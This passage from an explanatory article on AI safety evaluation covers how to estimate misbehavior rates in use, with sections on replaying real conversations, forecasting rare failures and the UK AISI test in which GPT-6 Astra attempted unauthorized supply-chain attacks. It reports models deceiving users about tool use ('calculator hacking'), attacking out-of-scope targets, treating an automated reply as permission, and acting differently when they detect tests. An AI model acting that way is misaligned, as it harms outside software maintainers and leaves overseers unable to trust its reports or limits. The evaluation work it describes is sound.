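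| Greedy decoding, any mixture of patient and pressing users | 0% | no variance to divide |

In the fourth row, the other nine tenths of the inputs keep the original mixture of patient and pressing users. The extra tenth halves the sampling share because those inputs differ greatly from the rest. A test author who collects a varied set of scenarios will therefore tend to find a larger input share than one who writes a narrow set. This may be one reason the ICC on GAIA differs between levels. Each level covers a limited range of difficulty, and combining the levels would add the differences between them to the input variance.

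Greedy decoding lowers the sampling share, but reducing the temperature can raise it. Here the share rises from 79% to 84% when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5. The probabilities for patient and pressing users are both below 50%, so both move toward zero, and the difference between them shrinks along with the rate.

A paired comparison could give a different share. If the developer compared the assistant with an update that had the same p(x) on every input, sampling would account for all of the variance in the paired differences in any of the tests at T = 1. This includes the varied set, where sampling accounts for 41% of the variance for the assistant alone.

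The same labels can give different shares of the variance when analyzed on different scales. Messing's figure of 44% for the interaction between response and judge comes from a scale on which a change from 94% to 97% is a small step of three points. On a log-odds scale, the same change is large because it roughly doubles the odds that a response is safe. When Messing repeated the analysis on that scale, the interaction accounted for 87% of the variance. The order of the main sources stayed the same, but he cautions that the shares are not intrinsic quantities and that the expected gains from adding judges or items do not transfer to tests with a different base rate.

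## From a tested rate to a rate in use

A developer who measures a behavior rate of 10% usually wants to know what rate to expect in use. Inputs arrive with different frequencies in use than in the test, which changes the rate only to the extent that p(x) differs between inputs. For example, model A might have a p(x) of 10% on every input, while model B always shows the behavior on a tenth of the test inputs and never on the rest. If the inputs that trigger model B make up 0.1% of real use, its rate falls to 0.1%, while model A's rate stays at 10%.

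### Reweighting a test result

A tester who knows how often each input occurs in use can correct the rate without running the model again. Let U(x) be the frequency of input x in use and D(x) its frequency in the test. The rate in use is

R(w, d, U) = Σ_x U(x) p(x; w, d) = Σ_x D(x) × [U(x)/D(x)] × p(x; w, d)

The ratio U(x)/D(x) is a weight. An input that is twice as common in use as in the test counts double.

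Testers rarely know how often a single input occurs in use, so they sort inputs into groups. In the invented test of a programming assistant, a quarter of the 1,000 responses went to users pressing for a release. Those users received 85 false reports, and patient users received 15. If only 5% of real users press for a release, each response to a pressing user gets a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and each response to a patient user gets a weight of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. The corrected rate is (85 × 0.2 + 15 × 1.27)/1,000, or about 3.6%, compared with an uncorrected rate of 10%.

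The input variance limits how far this correction can move the rate. If every input that occurs in use could also have appeared in the test, the weights average 1 over the test inputs, and the change in the rate equals the covariance between the weight and p(x). It follows that

|R(U) − R(D)| ≤ SD(weight) × SD(p(x))

where SD(p(x)) is the square root of the input variance. For model A this is zero, so no change in the frequencies of the tested inputs can affect its rate. For the assistant, the two standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.14. Their product, 6.4 percentage points, is exactly the fall from 10% to 3.6%, because with only two groups the limit is always reached.

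The correction works only if the behavior rate differs between the groups the tester chose. Sorting the assistant's inputs by programming language would leave the rate at 10% if pressing users were equally common in every language. The corrected rate can also rest on very little data. If a group supplies ten of the 1,000 responses but makes up half of real use, half of the corrected rate depends on those ten responses. The weights also can't correct for a difference in decoding, such as when a system is tested with greedy decoding but samples in use, because decoding changes p(x) itself.

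For inputs that are absent from the test, D(x) is zero and the weight is undefined, so the tester can only set limits on the overall rate. If a share a of real use is unlike anything in the test, and the corrected rate on the rest is r, the overall rate lies between (1 − a)r and (1 − a)r + a. With r = 3.6% and a = 5%, the overall rate is between 3.4% and 8.4%. When a behavior is rare, even a small gap in coverage can make this range very wide compared with r. If the rate on the covered inputs is one in a million and the test misses 0.1% of real use, the overall rate could be anywhere from about one in a million to about one in a thousand.

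### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a similar product can avoid most of this by testing on inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. A language model then labeled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. After releasing the new model, they labeled its real conversations the same way and compared the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

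Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the observed ones. Across 60 combinations of behavior and release, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates was 0.91. But a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly too, because some of these behaviors are far more common than others under every model.

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with that simple forecast for GPT-5.4, the most recent of the four releases. The replay came closer for 11 of 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed between models, which favors a forecast of no change. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay was closer for eight of those. For 13 large changes, both the replay and OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts could be used to predict whether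 the rate would rise or fall. The replay was right for 12 and the difficult prompts for seven.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what the paper calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and inputs are the same, any gap between that result and the observed rate must come mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. The gap between this replay and the replay of older conversations shows the effect of the change in inputs. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. The change in inputs alone would have caused a worst error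 of a factor of about 2.5. In this case, then, the shift from one model's users to the next model's users mattered less than the imperfect copy of the setup. But these were successive versions of one chat product, so the result is little evidence about a model that people start using for new kinds of work.

Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The typical behavior's rate varied more within one release than it changed from one release to the next, although system prompt updates may have caused part of the variation within a release. A "rate in use" therefore needs a date as well as a population of users.

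Outside testers cannot replay a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether public conversations can replace them. The main paper reports results for WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models. Predictions from replaying 100,000 of these conversations for each of three newer models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, WildChat correctly predicted which would misbehave more often, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. WildChat is useful for roughly ranking behaviors by frequency but weak for choosing between models.

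Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models seldom recognize them as tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary test sets as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the replayed ones. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its p(x) differs between ordinary test inputs and real ones, and reweighting the test inputs would not reveal the difference.

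Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model then compared a real run with an imitated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool results.

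### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures at volumes much larger than the test. Their method relies on the fact that a request can have a p(x) of 0.1% or 0.001% even if none of its sampled responses showed the behavior.

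They estimated p(x) in three ways. The one that takes the least compute is to choose one sentence containing the dangerous information and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This needs only a single run of the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. The second is to supply the beginning of that sentence and measure the probability of its key word. This gives higher values but assumes that the user can write the start of the model's response. The third is to sample many responses and count those that contain the key word, which is the most realistic method but takes the most compute. Most of the experiments on dangerous information used the first two.

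Since most requests have a negligible p(x), much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest values. Let Q(n) be the value that p(x) exceeds on one request in n. A test of 1,000 requests gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) has to be extrapolated. To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

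which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models' prediction errors shrink during training. For this family, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is close to a straight line at high scores. If ψ_n is the score that one request in n exceeds, then

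ln(1/n) = aψ_n + b

and therefore ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints the last formula with the sign of b reversed, which does not follow from the line before it.) Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). The method finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that p(x) exceeds 0.01% on one request in 100 and 0.1% on one in 1,000. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so −ln p shrank by a quarter when n grew tenfold from 100 to 1,000. A straight line in ψ means that −ln p shrinks by another quarter each time n grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore that p(x) exceeds 0.56% on one request in 10,000 and 2.1% on one in 100,000.

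The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests designed to draw out the answer. The researchers measured p(x) on these requests for four Anthropic models, made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against larger ones. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the paper's average errors as factors, converted from powers of ten.

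| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) among all the requests | factor of about 50 | factor of about 240 |
| Share of requests with p(x) above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one response per request | about 20 | about 330 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is large, though most of the probabilities involved were tiny. Forecasts of the highest p(x) were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts, and 86% of those from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This matters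 because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

The researchers also estimated p(x) the realistic way, by sampling at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. Forecasts of the highest p(x) were then off by a factor of only about 1.5 and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three out of four cases.

Another experiment examined a model's own choices instead of misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest p(x) on single questions were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed.

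None of these requests came from real users. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they did not study cases where the distributions differ. They changed only the number of requests, by up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use would be an increase of six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend that far, but they could not check forecasts that long.

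By the formula, if high-scoring requests are ten times as common in use as in the test, Q(n) in use equals Q(10n) in the test, so the tester can read the answer further along the same line. But the tester has to know this factor, which could be very large and could grow over time, because people who attack a model look for requests that work and keep using them.

The method can also fail without any shift when a behavior depends almost entirely on the input and hardly at all on sampling. It needs requests with intermediate values of p(x) to form a slope. Suppose a model like B always shows a behavior when a request contains a particular phrase, which happens once in 100,000 requests, and p(x) is practically zero for all other requests. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the method could not then predict the behavior from the ten highest scores.

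### The figure for GPT-6 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The full account, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), rounds these figures to 29% and 6%.

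In each run, the model had to solve a difficult security puzzle and was permitted to act only on a specified set of computers. A supply-chain attack tampers with outside software that the target depends on, and that software was off limits here. A run counted toward the 29% if the model tried to get harmful code into an outside project, whether or not the project's simulated owner accepted it.

| Part of the test | What it consisted of |
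|---|---|
| Fixed | The model, its highest reasoning effort, a limit of 200 turns, the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off, and an automated reply to any question from the model |
| Varied between scenarios | 100 scenarios written by a language model, most of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts |
| Varied between the five runs of a scenario | The model's own output and the simulated computers' responses, which another language model wrote |

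The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be luck. With 100 scenarios and five runs of each, Astra's rate would have a standard error of 2.0 percentage points if all 500 runs were independent, and 4.5 points if every scenario always gave the same result. Even in the latter case, the gap of 23 points is more than four standard errors. (This treats the scenarios as independent, though one procedure generated them all.)

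The total does not show how the cases were distributed across scenarios. A rate of 29.2% in 500 runs is 146 cases, which could be all five runs of about 29 scenarios, or one or two runs of nearly every scenario. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behavior in early tests, Astra reached this stage in 26 of 50 runs. If those runs are among the 500, the rate on the other 90 scenarios was about 27%, so the behavior was not confined to those ten. Part of the variation between runs also comes from the simulation, because the model that ran it could go back and try a different approach.

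The rate depends strongly on wording. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten worst scenarios, the count fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An operator who always includes such a sentence should expect a much lower rate than one who doesn't, though evidently not zero.

The scaffold probably contributed too. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The scaffold always replied that Astra should proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. Sol never asked, so replacing the automated reply with a person who could say no might narrow the gap between the two models.

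Astra also often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. It seemed to do so more than the earlier models, which may explain part of the increase. Souly and colleagues don't think this makes the result harmless, since Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. AISI has also seen similar behavior outside simulations. It had earlier run one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all of those actions and Sol took two, so these runs don't provide a rate for Astra.

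The 29.2% therefore supports the claim that Astra attempts these attacks more often than Sol in this simulation, with the filters off. It does not establish how often Astra would do so across security tests, let alone ordinary conversations, because the scenarios came from instructions that described which situations were likely to produce the behavior. Converting the figure into a rate in use requires knowing how often such situations arise. If, hypothetically, one agent task in 10,000 resembled the scenarios and p(x) stayed the same, the rate would be about 29 in a million tasks, before subtracting any attempts that the filters blocked. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented for illustration, and it could be too low for a company that runs only security tests.

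OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that the model is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra, about 0.06%, and 73 for Sol. Both rankings can be correct because the tests counted different acts on different inputs, and a model can have a higher p(x) than another on security puzzles but a lower one on office work. Which model causes more incidents in use depends on how much of each kind of work people give it.

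### Retries and repairs

Once a tester knows the rate in use, they can calculate the expected number of incidents without knowing how p(x) is distributed. If 10,000 different requests each get one response, a rate of 10% means about 1,000 incidents. The chance of at least one incident doesn't depend on the distribution either, as long as every request is new.

Sending the same request again is different, because the risk then depends on whether the rate comes from sampling randomness or from variation between requests. Suppose a laboratory runs Astra five times on one security challenge similar to those in the Institute's test. If every challenge has a p(x) of 29.2%, the chance of at least one attempted attack is 82%. If Astra always attempts an attack on 29.2% of challenges and never on the rest, the chance remains 29.2%. In the second case, an operator who saw one run without an attempt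 could rule out attempts in later runs of that challenge. In the first case, each later run would still have a 29.2% chance of one.

The split also determines which repairs work. One option is to block the inputs that most often produce the behavior, and another is to check each response and generate a new one if it shows the behavior. With a perfect checker and one replacement, an incident remains only if both responses are bad. The remaining rate is the average of p(x)², which equals

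R² + input variance

The table gives the remaining incidents for 10,000 requests, including model C, which has a p(x) of 50% on a fifth of inputs and 0% on the rest.

| Repair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Block the tenth of requests with the highest p(x) | 900 | 0 | 500 |
| Replace each bad response once | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |

Blocking requests helps with model A only on the requests it turns away, and replacing responses doesn't help with model B. Real filters and checkers also make mistakes, and users may rephrase a blocked request until it gets through. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one dangerous response could be high even when no single request had a high p(x). In such cases, blocking the worst requests would leave much of the danger.

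A developer can easily mistake sampling randomness for a successful fix. Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs produces 100 incidents. The developer rewrites the system prompt, reruns those 100 inputs and sees only ten incidents. With model A, this would happen even if the new prompt had no effect, because each input has only a 10% chance of producing the behavior again. With model B, all 100 incidents would recur if the prompt had no effect. Also rerunning the 100 inputs with the old prompt would show how much of the drop is due to the new one.

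This affects tests built from past failures. After pausing internal use of a long-running agent, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the agent's failures. It reports that progress on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use. Behavior in use is better evidence than the test results because OpenAI did not select the inputs in use for having caused failures before.
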